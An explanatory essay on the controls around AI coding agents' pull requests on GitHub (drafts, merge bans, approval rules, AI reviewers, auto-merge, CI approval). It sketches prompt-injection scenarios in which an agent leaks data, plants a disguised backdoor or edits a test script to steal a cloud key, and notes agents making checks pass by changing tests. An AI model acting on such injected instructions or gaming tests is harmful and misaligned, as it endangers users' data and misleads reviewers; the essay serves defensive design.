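Many web teams use a hosting service that builds a preview, a temporary copy of the site, each time someone pushes to a branch, so that colleagues can try changes without installing anything. Suppose an online shop's previews connect to its real customer database. When Copilot pushes to its own branch, as the rule allows, unreviewed code starts running with access to customers' addresses. Workflow approval holds back the agent's CI workflows, but a hosting service that GitHub notifies directly of each push does not have to wait for that approval.

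The shop could tell the hosting service to ignore branches whose names begin with copilot/. Before March 2026 that would have covered all of Copilot's pushes, but now it misses those Copilot makes to a colleague's pull request. Giving every preview made-up data is safer because it works regardless of the branch's name or who wrote the code.

Anthropic warns that a comment from Claude could also trigger infrastructure changes. While auto-fix is on, Claude can reply to reviewers from the user's GitHub account, and some repositories use tools such as Atlantis or Terraform Cloud that change cloud infrastructure in response to comments. Anthropic suggests considering turning auto-fix off in repositories where a comment can trigger a deployment. The same caution makes sense in repositories where a push can trigger one.

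Anyone with write access can also mention @copilot on a colleague's pull request and have the agent add commits to it. They could already push to the colleague's branch by hand, but people seldom do that without asking, and writing a short comment is much easier. The colleague may then unexpectedly find that Git rejects their next push until they combine the agent's commits with their own.

GitHub's October 2025 arrangement handled this better. Copilot put its changes in a separate pull request, and the original branch stayed as it was unless the colleague decided to merge them. Copilot can still do this, but what was once fixed behavior now depends on whether the user remembers to ask and whether Copilot interprets the request correctly. A direct push is more convenient for fixing a failing test on one's own pull request, but a separate pull request is more considerate when working on someone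 else's, and it would have been a better default.

The branch behind a pull request may also be one that a whole team shares. Some teams collect finished work on a branch called develop and open a pull request from it into main before each release. If someone mentions @copilot on that pull request, the agent can write to develop, which everyone else is building on, though the default branch is still safe. A team that works this way needs a rule for develop as well as for main.

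Copilot doesn't accept such requests on pull requests from forks, which are copies of a repository under another account. Outsiders usually contribute to public projects through forks, so this restriction keeps Copilot from changing branches in their repositories.

### One repository at a time

Copilot can work in only one repository and open exactly one pull request per task, which makes changes that span repositories harder to coordinate. If a shop keeps its order form and warehouse software in separate repositories, renaming the postcode field in both takes two tasks and two pull requests, and a person has to make sure they go live together. But the limit also prevents a malicious issue in the order form's repository from leading Copilot to alter the warehouse software.

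Claude Code allows several repositories in one session. Its proxy passes on GitHub API requests, which programs use to read issues or open pull requests, only for repositories attached to the session. It also blocks downloads of packaged copies of other projects' public code through GitHub's usual addresses. The proxy blocks GraphQL, a query language that GitHub offers for more complex requests, even if the user has supplied a different token. All GraphQL requests go to the same address, with the repository named inside the query, which probably makes them harder for a proxy to check.

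Which repositories a developer can attach depends on how they connected to GitHub. They can install Anthropic's GitHub app on chosen repositories. They can also run the command /web-setup, which sends Anthropic the token that GitHub's command-line tool already uses on their computer. According to Anthropic, a cloud session the developer starts can then access any repository the token can. For a longtime employee, that may be all of their employer's code. On Anthropic's Team and Enterprise plans, /web-setup works only if an owner has enabled it.

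The repository limit matters most when an agent works on a public repository, because anything it pushes there is published. Suppose the shop shares its postcode checker as open source software. Copilot, asked for realistic tests, writes a file containing the addresses of forty real customers and pushes it to copilot/add-tests. Anyone can now read the addresses, even though the agent pushed to the correct branch and nobody has approved the changes or merged them into main. Deleting the branch won't remove any copies that other people have already made.

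A firewall doesn't help, because the agent has to reach GitHub. In the Claude Cowork attack, stolen files similarly left through an approved address. Claude Code sends GitHub traffic through a separate proxy whatever network access the user has allowed, so a session otherwise cut off from the internet can still push to a public branch. Copilot scans its new code for secrets and tries to remove any it finds before they get into the repository. Such scans look for keys and passwords, so they can miss a customer's address, which looks like ordinary test data.

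The customers are protected because Copilot normally has no access to their addresses. By default it reads only the repository it is working on, and if that repository is public, most of what the agent could leak is public already. But it could also leak secrets that someone has given it, or data from private sources that administrators have connected through MCP. An MCP connection whose token can write to GitHub may also let the agent make changes that its push limit doesn't cover. A Claude Code session with both a public and a private repository attached carries a similar risk, because a prompt injection in a public issue could lead Claude to copy private code into a public branch. Teams can avoid most of this risk by not giving agents that work in public repositories access to private data.

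## Draft pull requests and who may merge them

A branch limit keeps an agent's code off main until somebody merges it. GitHub adds a stage before the merge by having Copilot open its pull requests as drafts. Nobody can merge a draft, and GitHub doesn't automatically ask anyone to review it. At the online shop, the payments team therefore isn't asked to review Copilot's postcode fix while the agent is still trying to make its tests pass. Anyone can still open the draft and comment on it.

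In November 2026, GitHub's guide for enterprise owners still listed the ban on Copilot merging pull requests. It did not mention the ban on Copilot marking drafts as ready. The latest evidence for that ban is GitHub's documentation from April 2026.

That documentation also says that a human must review Copilot's drafts, but the two bans don't enforce that review. In a repository without required approvals, the requester can mark the draft ready and merge it without opening any of the files.

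The draft stage applies only to pull requests that Copilot opens. If a developer mentions @copilot on a colleague's pull request that is already marked ready, Copilot adds its commits directly to that pull request, and nobody has to mark it ready again.

### Opening, marking ready and merging

The maker of an agent can require a person to act when the pull request opens, when it stops being a draft, or when it merges. A person who reads the diff (the changed lines) before the pull request opens can discard bad work without using colleagues' time. Marking a draft ready means reviewers will have to spend time on it. A company that wants a person at only one of these points should choose the merge, because that person can see the final code, the test results and the reviewers' comments.

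If a developer has Copilot cloud agent work on a branch first, the developer decides when to open the pull request. But if a developer assigns Copilot an issue, it opens a linked draft shortly after starting work, according to GitHub's troubleshooting advice of June 2026. Copilot asks for a review when it finishes. Microsoft's *Assigning, tracking, and troubleshooting Copilot Cloud Agent tasks* states that Copilot's pull requests are always drafts.

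Claude Code on the web pushes its branch to GitHub when it reaches a stopping point. In the routine Anthropic describes, the user then reads the diff and clicks "Create PR". To open a draft instead, the user has to right-click the button and change it to "Create draft PR". Otherwise the pull request is ready for review from the start, and GitHub can request reviews from the code owners immediately. That is reasonable if the user has read the diff, because marking a draft ready is supposed to show that someone has done so.

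Anthropic's quickstart for these sessions doesn't mention a ban on merging like the one on Copilot. GitHub would also have trouble imposing one, because a merge by Claude, like its pushes, would presumably count as the user's own.

OpenAI's *Codex web* states that Codex can create pull requests from its work, but not who initiates them. The forum user's complaint about having to click a button for each pull request suggests that a person did so in ordinary web tasks. Developers can also tag @codex on an issue or pull request to have it propose changes. Google's Jules worked much like Claude in 2025. The user reviewed the finished changes and chose whether to publish them as a branch or a pull request, although software that started tasks through Jules's API could have pull requests created automatically.

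In the forum thread *Cloud Agents API*, a user reported that the pull requests Cursor's cloud agents opened automatically were ready for review until July 10, 2026, and drafts from July 11, although the user had changed nothing. Cursor's documentation described the setting only as a choice of whether to open a pull request when the agent finished, and didn't specify whether it would be a draft. Some other users had asked for drafts, and others for pull requests that were ready for review. Anyone who wants agents' work to start as a draft should therefore check that the product guarantees it.

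### Is a draft only a label?

One click removes draft status, and GitHub doesn't check whether the person who clicks has read the code. A developer could remove it from ten Copilot drafts in a minute. Users of Claude Code approve nearly all of its permission prompts, and there is little reason to expect developers to take more care with a button they have to click for every draft. On this view, draft status doesn't ensure that anyone reads the code, and a team that wants this needs required approvals.

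The argument works for human authors, who can remove the draft label from their own pull requests, but not for Copilot, which couldn't do so according to GitHub's April documentation. If hidden text in an issue takes control of the agent, it might write a backdoor and describe it as a spelling correction, but it can't mark the pull request as ready for the payments team to review. A person has to do that, and the pull request's timeline shows who did.

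The engineers who build Claude Code apply a similar idea to merging. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Osmani, Lunt and Wang, 2026) uses the phrase "You land it, you own it", where "land" means merge. The team tries to spend as little human time on review as it can without causing more reverts or incidents, which makes it more important that someone is responsible for each change.

The reply is right that draft status reliably stops Copilot from promoting its own work, but it is rather hopeful about the person, whose name in the timeline is mostly useful after something has gone wrong. The ban on merging would keep the backdoor off main even without the draft stage. The draft stage mainly spares reviewers from requests to read code that the requester hasn't yet accepted. For a team that receives dozens of agents' pull requests a week, that may be reason enough to keep it.

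### Fixes after the pull request opens

A person who marks a pull request ready has seen, at most, the code that existed at that time. Agents can now keep changing the code afterwards without a new request.

With auto-fix, Claude investigates each failed check or review comment. According to Anthropic, Claude pushes a change if it is confident in the fix and the fix doesn't conflict with earlier instructions. If a comment is ambiguous, or acting on it would affect the software's architecture, Claude asks the user first. For example, if a reviewer writes "this should accept Irish postcodes too", Claude might add them while the author is away. Auto-fix can't react to merge conflicts, because GitHub sends no notification when a change to main creates one. The user has to open the session and ask Claude to resolve the conflict.

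Auto-fix leaves the decision to merge to a person, but that person may have read an earlier version of the code. If the lead developer reads the postcode fix on Monday and merges it on Tuesday, the merge includes whatever Claude pushed overnight. The developer can read the new commits, and Claude labels its replies to reviewers as coming from Claude Code, but the developer has to notice that the pull request has changed.

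Anthropic's description of auto-fix also doesn't mention any limit on whose comments Claude acts on. On GitHub, only people with write access can start Copilot with a comment, and maintainers of a public project would want a similar rule for an agent that responds to comments without anyone calling it.

Copilot used to need a separate request for each fix. GitHub's *Fix merge conflicts in three clicks with Copilot cloud agent* (2026) describes how a developer requests a fix by submitting a comment. Copilot then resolves the conflict, checks that the build and tests still pass, and pushes the result, so the developer expects that particular change.

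By November 2026, GitHub also offered "Watch and fix". The user chooses failed CI workflows, merge conflicts or both, and Copilot repairs them as they arise. Users can have this turn on automatically for every pull request they create. Copilot posts updates in the timeline explaining why it started work. It doesn't address review comments in this mode, which is sensible because a comment often calls for a decision about what the software should do.

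### Agreeing to merge in advance

Auto-merge lets a person agree to a merge in advance. According to GitHub's *Automatically merging a pull request*, anyone with write access can turn it on for a pull request that is still waiting for required reviews or checks, if the repository allows the feature. GitHub then merges the pull request once those requirements are met.

The person who turns on auto-merge decides to merge based on the code at that moment. If a finished change is only waiting for a slow test, GitHub usually merges that same code. But if an agent is still fixing failures, GitHub may merge code that person has never seen.

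Letting an agent fix a failed check without review is particularly risky, because it can make the check pass by changing the test instead of correcting the code. Suppose a test at the shop expects the order form to reject "ABC" as a postcode, and the new code accepts it. If the agent changes the test and auto-merge is on, GitHub can merge the faulty code as soon as the checks pass. By default, someone must first let the CI workflows run on Copilot's new commits, but that person may be considering whether the code is safe to run rather than whether it is ready to merge.

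GitHub turns auto-merge off if someone without write access pushes new changes or switches the branch the pull request merges into. This protects against an outsider who waits for approval and then adds different changes. Pushes by agents probably don't trigger this rule. Claude pushes with the user's credentials, so its fixes would count as coming from someone with write access. Copilot's fixes apparently don't turn auto-merge off either, since GitHub suggests combining auto-merge with "Watch and fix".

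Claude's desktop app puts auto-fix and auto-merge next to each other. According to Anthropic's *Desktop application*, if the user turns on auto-merge, Claude combines the commits into one and merges the pull request once all checks pass. This works only if the repository allows GitHub's own auto-merge. Anthropic's February 2026 announcement, *Bringing automated preview, review, and merge to Claude Code on desktop*, describes a developer who opens a pull request, moves on to another task and comes back to find the first one merged. The developer approved the merge by turning on auto-merge, and may not have seen any of the fixes Claude made between then and the merge.

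The GitHub Copilot app's Agent Merge has a similar effect but can make a wider range of repairs. When a user enables it, a Copilot session reads the pull request, fixes whatever is blocking it and merges it as soon as GitHub allows. The session can address review comments as well as failed checks and conflicts. It runs in the background and continues after the app restarts.

The rule that Copilot can't merge applies to Copilot in the cloud, whereas GitHub describes the app as a desktop program for directing agent sessions, including sessions on local copies of a repository. The app's user chooses to merge by enabling Agent Merge, after seeing the pull request but before the repairs.

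Agent Merge can also act on a reviewer's comment without the discussion the reviewer wanted. If someone on the payments team asks why the fix removed a length check, they may want to discuss the answer. The agent's job is to clear whatever blocks the merge, so it could restore the check, or do something that only appears to answer the question, and merge before the reviewer returns. The repository's rules determine whether it has to wait for the reviewer.

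The cloud version of Agent Merge is "Watch and fix", which keeps a pull request ready to merge but leaves the merge to a person or to auto-merge. With auto-merge on, the result can be much the same as in the app. Copilot writes the last commits, the requirements pass, and GitHub merges code that the user hasn't read. The cloud agent has kept to its limit because it hasn't merged anything, but a ban on merging only controls who decides to merge and doesn't ensure that this person has seen the final code.

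The open source machine learning library PyTorch has its own merging tool, *mergedog* (2026), which takes more account of what people have seen. A maintainer's approval covers the exact state of the code at that moment and the text visible on the pull request page. The tool halts if anything arrives later from an untrusted source. It also removes material that a reviewer could easily miss, such as the contents of collapsed sections, from the description and comments before the agent reads them.

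GitHub could apply a stricter version of this rule by turning off auto-merge whenever an agent pushes. This would be less convenient for developers, who would have to review the changes again after each repair. The extra review would be tedious for a spelling correction but worthwhile for a change to the order form.

Anthropic moved toward fewer human steps in November 2026, when it introduced Claude Ship. AlternativeTo's *Claude Ship adds AI pull request reviews, fixes and approvals* (2026) describes the product as a combination of Claude's code review and two new agents in beta. PR Steward responds to failing checks, review feedback and merge conflicts, including the conflicts that auto-fix misses. Claude Approvals can approve changes that a team's policy permits and requires human sign-off on others.

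A developer opens a pull request and hands over the remaining work with the command /ship. *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code* (Osmani, 2026) reports that an agent commonly does this work on the Claude Code team, and that developers often return to a pull request the agent has already updated. Osmani finds this more productive and more enjoyable, which is easy to believe of small repairs that would otherwise interrupt other work. But *Anthropic's new Claude Ship service hands the reins to agents to fix* (Kobie, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning that Claude Ship may miss bugs and security vulnerabilities.

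If a team's policy lets Claude approve a change, the repository counts that approval, and auto-merge is on, typing /ship could be the last thing a person does before the code reaches main. When they type it, the reviewer hasn't yet commented and the agent hasn't yet made its fixes.

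## Who may approve the agent's pull requests

Required approvals are based on a two-person rule that someone besides the author should judge each change. A colleague may notice a mistake the author missed, and an author who wants to slip in something harmful has to fool or recruit someone else. GitHub applies the rule by counting approvals and not letting authors approve their own pull requests. This works only if GitHub records the right person as the author.

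Suppose Ana, a developer at the online shop, wants the order form to accept a discount code that only she knows. She needs a colleague's approval if she writes the change herself, but if she has Copilot write it, Copilot is the formal author of the pull request. Without a further rule, Ana could then approve the pull request, and the change would go into main without anyone else having seen it.

Ana could do the same thing innocently with the postcode fix. She might argue that her approval is a proper review because she didn't write the code, and she may well catch a slip by reading it fresh. But she also chose and worded the task. If she has misunderstood which postcodes the shop needs to accept, the agent's code will probably contain the same misunderstanding and look right to her. Her argument also doesn't address the discount code.

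### The requester's approval

When someone asks Copilot to create a pull request, GitHub does not count that person's approval of it. If Ana makes the request, she needs an approval from Ben on the payments team, or from two colleagues if the shop requires two approvals.

GitHub has changed how it describes this rule. During the agent's preview, GitHub's *Reviewing a pull request created by Copilot* said that users "won't be able to approve" pull requests they had initiated by assigning an issue to Copilot. GitHub's current guide says instead that the requester's approval "won't count toward the required number". Microsoft's training unit still says that the requester can't approve at all.

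The two versions have the same effect on merging, since someone else has to approve either way. But under the current wording, Ana can submit an approval that GitHub doesn't count. This lets her record that she has read the code, but it could also mislead a colleague who sees her approval and assumes the review is done. If the shop has a release script that looks for any approval instead of relying on GitHub's count, the script might accept hers.

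The current wording also fits the product better, because the preview wording mentioned only assigned issues and people can now start Copilot in several other ways.

### Approvals by GitHub Actions

GitHub dealt with a similar problem in 2022 involving GitHub Actions. A developer could open a pull request and add a workflow that approved it. Because the approval came from the GitHub Actions account, GitHub counted it as a review by someone other than the developer. According to PortSwigger's *Uncheck risky setting option offered*, an attacker needed to compromise only one user's account to try this.

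In January, GitHub (2022) gave organization administrators a setting to stop these approvals from counting. The approvals still counted by default, to avoid breaking existing workflows. In May, GitHub (2022) extended the setting so that it could also stop Actions from creating pull requests. This can also block the reverse trick, in which a workflow opens the pull request and the developer approves it. Ana's plan for the discount code is the same, except that Copilot opens the pull request instead of a workflow.

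The setting "Allow GitHub Actions to create and approve pull requests" is among the workflow permissions in an organization's Actions settings. *actions_can_approve_pull_requests*, a policy page from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), rates letting workflows approve pull requests as a high-severity misconfiguration and describes it as GitHub's default. That description seems out of date for at least some repositories, because GitHub's later documentation states that workflows in a new repository under a personal account can't create or approve pull requests by default.

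Administrators who rely on the requester rule should check this setting too, because an approval from GitHub Actions could get around the rule. Ana could ask Copilot to include a workflow that approves its own pull request. By default, the workflow would wait until someone with write access let it run, but Ana has write access and could do that herself.

### When the requester isn't obvious

The requester rule is simple to apply when one person starts the agent and the agent writes every change, but real pull requests often don't fit that pattern.

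People can correct Copilot's work by pushing their own commits to its branch. If Ana does this, her approval still doesn't count, and Ben reviews her lines along with Copilot's. But if Ben pushes a small correction and then approves the pull request, his approval counts because Copilot is still the formal author, even though perhaps nobody else has read his correction. This happens with human authors too. To prevent it, GitHub's rulesets can require the latest push to be approved by someone other than the person who made it.

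Ben could instead ask Copilot to make the correction. He would then have given the agent part of its task, so a strict two-person rule would disqualify him too. GitHub's documentation doesn't settle this case, but Microsoft's unit applies the ban to the person who requested the pull request, so Ben could still approve it. That is probably the better rule, because disqualifying Ben would leave nobody to approve the change in a team of two, and would give reviewers in larger teams a reason not to ask for corrections.

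Another difficulty arises when Ana writes an issue describing the change she wants but asks Ben to assign it to Copilot. GitHub records Ben as the requester, so Ana's approval of the pull request counts, although she specified the change and may be the only person who reads it.

Ana needs much less from Ben when she asks him to assign an issue than when she asks him to approve her own pull request without reading it. Arguably no approval system survives two colleagues who cooperate, but in approving the pull request Ben would know that he was vouching for the code. Assigning an issue is a small favor that people do without thinking of it as a security decision. GitHub can't easily detect this because it records who assigned the issue but not whose idea the change was. A team can deal with it by agreeing that whoever wrote the task leaves the approval to someone else.

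Agents from other companies raise a different problem, which depends on the account they use. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026), which looked for agents' work in public GitHub data, found that some agents act through bot accounts, while others use the user's own login and leave a recognizable line of text in the pull request.

If an agent opens a pull request under Ana's login, GitHub lists Ana as the author, so she can't approve it. This holds even if GitHub can't detect that an agent was involved. But if the agent's access token permits reviews, the agent might also be able to approve other people's pull requests as Ana, and GitHub would count each one as a person's approval.

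If the agent uses its vendor's bot account, Ana is not the author, and she may be able to give the required approval herself, which GitHub stops her from doing with Copilot. GitHub's review guide states the requester rule only for Copilot. GitHub runs Copilot, so it knows who requested the work, but it may have no reliable record of who gave another company's bot its task. GitLab handles this better by making the person who started the agent the author of the merge request. On GitHub, a team could require two approvals so that at least one comes from somebody other than Ana, but changes that people wrote themselves would then also need two reviewers.

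### Approvals by Copilot code review

All of these cases involve approval by a person. Since September 2026, approval can also come from Copilot code review, a GitHub feature that reads a pull request and comments on problems it finds. It is separate from Copilot cloud agent, but both can work on the same pull request.

According to an earlier version of GitHub's guide to Copilot code review, Copilot always left a "Comment" review, which had no effect on required approvals. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced two changes. Every review now includes an advisory assessment of whether the pull request is ready to approve, and administrators can let Copilot submit an actual approval, which counts toward the required number.

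Counting approvals are off by default, and GitHub still classes them as a public preview. Administrators can control them at three levels:

- At the enterprise level, they can keep approvals off everywhere or let each organization decide.
- At the organization level, they can turn approvals on or off for all repositories, turn them on for selected ones, or leave the choice to repository administrators.
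- At the repository level, they can turn approvals on or off and choose the file paths that Copilot may approve.

The file paths are the most useful of these controls. The shop could let Copilot approve changes to its help pages while leaving changes to the order form to human reviewers. A single switch for the whole repository would apply the same rule to a spelling correction and a change to card payments.

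If anyone pushes new commits after Copilot approves, GitHub dismisses the approval. The announcement compares this to a human reviewer's approval, but GitHub dismisses a person's approval only if the repository's rules require it. Copilot reviews the new commits only if someone requests another review or the repository is set to review new pushes automatically.

When Copilot code review automatically reviews new pushes, dismissing an earlier approval may not lead to another human review. Suppose Copilot cloud agent fixes a failed test after Copilot code review has approved the pull request. The push dismisses that approval but also starts another Copilot review, which can approve the pull request again. This is still better than letting the old approval cover unreviewed code, since Copilot has at least examined the latest version.

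### Can Copilot approve Copilot's work?

GitHub's documentation strongly suggests, but doesn't say outright, that Copilot's approval can count toward the required approvals on the cloud agent's pull requests. GitHub's guide to the feature states that Copilot's approval satisfies the required-approval rule "the same way a teammate's approval would", and it makes no exception for the agent's pull requests. Copilot can also review those pull requests. GitHub's *Copilot code review* (2026) announced in August that they could now get a full review, instead of the earlier, more limited one, when a repository requests reviews automatically.

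The ban on approving one's own pull request probably doesn't stop Copilot's reviewer from approving the cloud agent's pull requests either, because the reviewer has its own account, copilot-pull-request-reviewer[bot], according to GitHub's instructions for requesting a review from a program. The cloud agent still can't approve anything, but the reviewer, a separate Copilot product, can. Administrators who need certainty can try this in a test repository, since the feature is in preview and may change.

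If Copilot's approval counts, one person can take a change to main in a repository that requires one approval and nothing else. Suppose Ana assigns the task and Copilot writes the code. She lets the CI workflows run and marks the draft ready, which starts a review if the repository has automatic reviews on. Copilot's approval then meets the requirement, and Ana merges the pull request, even though her own approval wouldn't count.

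Cursor has been more explicit about wanting its products to work this way. In the forum thread *Approval Agent won't approve Cloud Agent-created PRs*, the user Reid_Greer reported that Cursor's approval agent had rated a pull request from its cloud agent as low risk and then declined to approve it. The automated check had passed but hadn't left the comment that the approval agent was looking for. Cursor changed this and asked the user to confirm that clean pull requests from the cloud agent now got automatic approval.

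A copy of Cursor's documentation at Tech Dev Notes (2026) states that approval agents "do not replace a full code review". The agents use a team's written policies, the findings of AI reviewers and a risk threshold to decide whether a pull request can go ahead or needs a person.

### Is that an independent review?

The best reason to treat Copilot's approval as a second opinion is that Copilot code review is a separate process from the one that writes the code. GitHub describes it as a purpose-built product with its own mix of models and prompts. It can examine the whole repository and doesn't have to rely on the cloud agent's description of the change, so it may catch a mistake that the agent missed.

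It can also do things that a hurried colleague may skip. GitHub's *Auto-resolution and analysis updates in Copilot code review* (2026) describes a reviewer that can build the software, run its tests and write small scripts to check a suspicion. The cheaper of its two review levels now combines the findings of several agents. In GitHub's experiments, this led developers to address an average of 47% more comments about high-severity problems and 11% more about low-severity ones than with GitHub's previous reviewer. This is evidence that the product has improved, but it doesn't show how the product compares with Ben.

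The comparison with Ben isn't relevant to someone who maintains a project alone. GitHub offers the feature on its individual plans, where code may get no review at all without Copilot.

The first argument against letting an AI reviewer approve the agent's pull requests is that the two may miss the same flaws if they rely on the same or closely related models. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb raise this concern but couldn't test it, because public records don't show which models the products used or which pull requests contained real defects. They propose planting known bugs in realistic pull requests and comparing reviewers that share the author's model with reviewers that don't. They also cite research in which language models favored text resembling their own.

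The researchers searched public GitHub activity from January 2024 to mid-April 2026 and identified about 2.8 million pull requests by agents. Of these, 8.8% had at least one review by an AI product. Among Copilot's pull requests with such a review, 95.7% had one from Copilot itself. Those reviews date from before Copilot could give an approval that counted toward the required approvals, and the researchers couldn't see whether a person had reviewed the same code.

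Copilot left an average of 2.35 comments on its own pull requests and 1.49 on those of other products. This is only weak evidence that it doesn't go easy on its own work. A small share of pull requests with many comments accounts for most of the difference, the changes may have differed in size and difficulty, and the number of comments doesn't show whether they were right.

A more concrete weakness is that the pull request can change the reviewer's instructions. Teams can put instructions for Copilot code review in repository files, and Copilot reads those files from the branch under review instead of from main. GitHub does this so that people can test new instructions before merging them. But it also means that Ana, or an agent that has followed a prompt injection, could add an instruction to treat secret discount codes as normal at this shop. Copilot might ignore or flag the instruction,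 but it might also follow it, whereas a human colleague doesn't take instructions from the change they are reviewing.

The two products also share connections to outside sources by default, because a repository's MCP settings apply to both. A misleading document in the shop's issue tracker could therefore influence both the code and its review. Administrators can stop code review from using these connections while leaving them available to the cloud agent.

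Copilot code review skips files that list a program's dependencies (the outside packages it uses), such as package.json and Gemfile.lock. A change to one of these files can bring in a malicious package without touching the program's own code. Administrators who turn on approvals should keep dependency files and instruction files out of the paths that Copilot may approve.

If Copilot declines to approve the discount code, Ana can also request another review, and language models don't always give the same answer. Suppose, for illustration, that Copilot wrongly approved a particular bad change 5% of the time and that each attempt was independent. Twenty requests would give her at least one approval with probability 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Real attempts on the same code wouldn't be independent, so the true figure could be much lower. But Ben would become suspicious long before the twentieth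 request.

How much these objections matter depends on why the shop wants a second opinion. Copilot's approval is a reasonable check for honest mistakes, particularly in files where a mistake would do little harm. It is a poor substitute for a second person if the shop is worried that Ana is misusing the agent, because she can influence both the code and the conditions of the review. GitHub still advises people in its guide to supplement Copilot's feedback with a human review.

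### What a review catches

A human review has limits too, and research on both kinds measures only part of what an approval is supposed to provide.

Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?*, studied how developers responded to CodeRabbit, a popular AI reviewer. They collected 31,073 of its comments that had received replies, from 10,191 pull requests in 239 open source projects. Developers rejected 56.3% of these comments, accepted 36.4%, and discussed the remaining 7.3% with colleagues.

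Of the rejected comments, 42% were valid, but the developer had chosen a simpler solution on purpose or preferred a different style. One developer, for example, had left out error handling because the code was a prototype. The other 58% were invalid, and most of those described a problem that didn't exist. Invalid comments made up about a third of the whole sample.

CodeRabbit had left 332,693 comments on code in these projects, but the study covers only the roughly 9% that got a reply. It leaves out cases where developers ignored the comment or fixed the problem without replying. The researchers sorted 297 comments by hand and had the language model GPT-5.1 label the rest. Its labels agreed substantially with theirs, but they had instructed it to count a reply as a rejection unless it clearly fitted one of the other two categories, which may have raised the rejection rate.

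The data also ends in September 2025. The share of accepted comments had been rising by about half a percentage point a month, and AI models have improved considerably since then, so the 56.3% figure describes CodeRabbit's first two years better than it describes an AI reviewer today.

Even a current figure of this kind would measure only false alarms, while the main question about approvals is how often an AI reviewer approves bad code. Checking ten imaginary bugs would waste part of Ben's afternoon, but a reviewer that overlooks the discount code lets it into main. To measure how often this happens, researchers would need to know which pull requests contained bad code, as in the experiment that Selvanayagam and Ghaleb propose.

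Human reviewers are not especially good at finding bugs either. Lin and colleagues cite a Microsoft figure that only about 15% of review comments point to a possible defect. Most concern how easy the code will be to understand and change later. Functional defects were the subject of 43.3% of CodeRabbit's comments, and developers accepted 36.2% of those comments. An AI reviewer may therefore be a useful addition to Ben's review, though Ben is more likely to know why the shop wants a postcode check.

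Studies of how people handle agents' pull requests, several of which Selvanayagam and Ghaleb summarize, have mostly tracked what happens to the code. Watanabe, Li and colleagues found that 45.1% of merged pull requests from Claude Code had needed additional changes, which suggests that people often do more than approve them. The figure doesn't show whether the rest were good enough without changes or whether reviewers missed something. Ehsani and colleagues (2026) found that agents' unmerged pull requests tended to be larger, touch more files and fail automated checks more often. That pattern could result from careful review or from merging whatever is small and passes its tests.

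Selvanayagam's earlier study, also from 2026, found that whether a pull request was merged depended more on the reviewers' involvement and the repository than on which agent wrote the code. Two other studies in the summary, on AI reviewers of agents' pull requests, found that developers adopted the AI's suggestions far less often than human reviewers' suggestions, and that involving agents could speed up decisions but didn't reliably improve the reviews. All these studies record what people did with pull requests, but none measures how many harmful changes were approved.

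### The load on reviewers

The requester rule sends each of Copilot's pull requests to a second person, and agents now start a great many pull requests. Reporting from GitHub's developer conference in October 2026, Constantin (2026) put their share at 40% in *GitHub launches Copilot Fusion as agents start 40% of pull requests*. That figure depends heavily on what counts as an agent's pull request, since some agents work under a person's login. It also doesn't measure reviewing time, because an agent's pull request may be a one-line correction or a rewrite of the order form.

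Still, agents make it much easier to produce changes than to review them. Ana can assign ten tasks before lunch, and if she and Ben are the only developers available, Ben has ten pull requests to review that afternoon. He can let them wait or read them less carefully. GitHub counts an approval the same way however long the review took.

The practical argument for letting Copilot approve some changes is that, if the shop limits its approvals to the help pages, Ben can spend his time on code that handles money. The shop can also make sure that a person reviews that code. GitHub's *Required reviewer rule is now generally available* (2026) describes a rule that requires a set number of approvals from a named team for chosen files. The shop could require one approval from the payments team for every change to the order form. The team would then review Ana's discount code even if Copilot had already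 approved it.

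## Human approval before CI workflows run

Ben wants to see test results before he reviews the postcode fix. A CI workflow has to run the agent's code to produce them, so the code runs before anyone has approved it.

If Copilot writes a line that deletes every order in the shop's database, the orders are safe until a computer with access to the database runs that line. A CI machine may well have such access, because some tests need a database password and some workflows deploy the site. GitHub also gives each workflow job a temporary access token for the repository, called GITHUB_TOKEN. Depending on its permissions, the token may allow changes to the code, so a program in a workflow can sometimes push where the agent can't.

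### A changed test script

Suppose the shop's test workflow starts on every pull request, copies the code from the branch and runs `scripts/test.sh`. The workflow's token can write to the repository because the workflow also saves screenshots of the order form there. The script receives a key to the shop's cloud account, where the tests use a copy of the database.

A stranger hides an instruction in a bug report, and Copilot follows it by adding two commands to scripts/test.sh. The first sends the cloud key to an outside address. The second pushes a commit to the release branch, from which the shop builds its mobile app. Copilot can't do either itself, because its session doesn't contain the key and it can push only to copilot/fix-postcode. But it can commit the changed script to copilot/fix-postcode.

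If the workflow started now, it would copy the branch and run the script, even though the workflow file hasn't changed. The first command would send the key to the attacker, and the agent's firewall wouldn't stop it because the workflow runs on a different machine. The second command would push to release, because GitHub's standard step for copying code lets later Git commands use the workflow's token by default.

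A ruleset on the release branch could block the push. If the push succeeded, it wouldn't start further workflows, because according to GitHub's *Triggering a workflow*, pushes that a workflow makes with GITHUB_TOKEN don't do so, to prevent endless loops. The malicious commit therefore wouldn't be built until something else started a build. However, the token can start workflows that accept manual starts, if its permissions allow that. The stolen cloud key would work from anywhere until the shop replaced it.

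### From cryptomining to Copilot

As a safeguard, GitHub holds workflows when Copilot opens a pull request or pushes changes until a person with write access presses "Approve and run workflows" on the pull request. GitHub treats Copilot "like an outside contributor in an open source project", according to its March 2026 announcement, *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows*.

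GitHub originally introduced this approval to stop people from mining cryptocurrency on its machines. In April 2021, GitHub (2021) reported that attackers were opening pull requests from forks to run mining code in public projects' workflows, which could also get the maintainers' accounts flagged or blocked. GitHub decided to direct its penalties at the account that hosted the fork, and to require a maintainer's approval before workflows ran for a first-time contributor. Maintainers couldn't opt out at first, but in July GitHub gave them more control over when approval was required. In November 2022, GitHub offered a similar approval for private forks, for companies that want to review code from other teams before it runs.

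In 2021, workflows for pull requests from public forks already ran with a read-only token and no secrets, according to GitHub. If a maintainer approved a bad run, it probably wasted only some computing time. Copilot, however, pushes to a branch inside the repository, where a workflow can have a write token and the repository's secrets, so approving a bad run can do much more damage.

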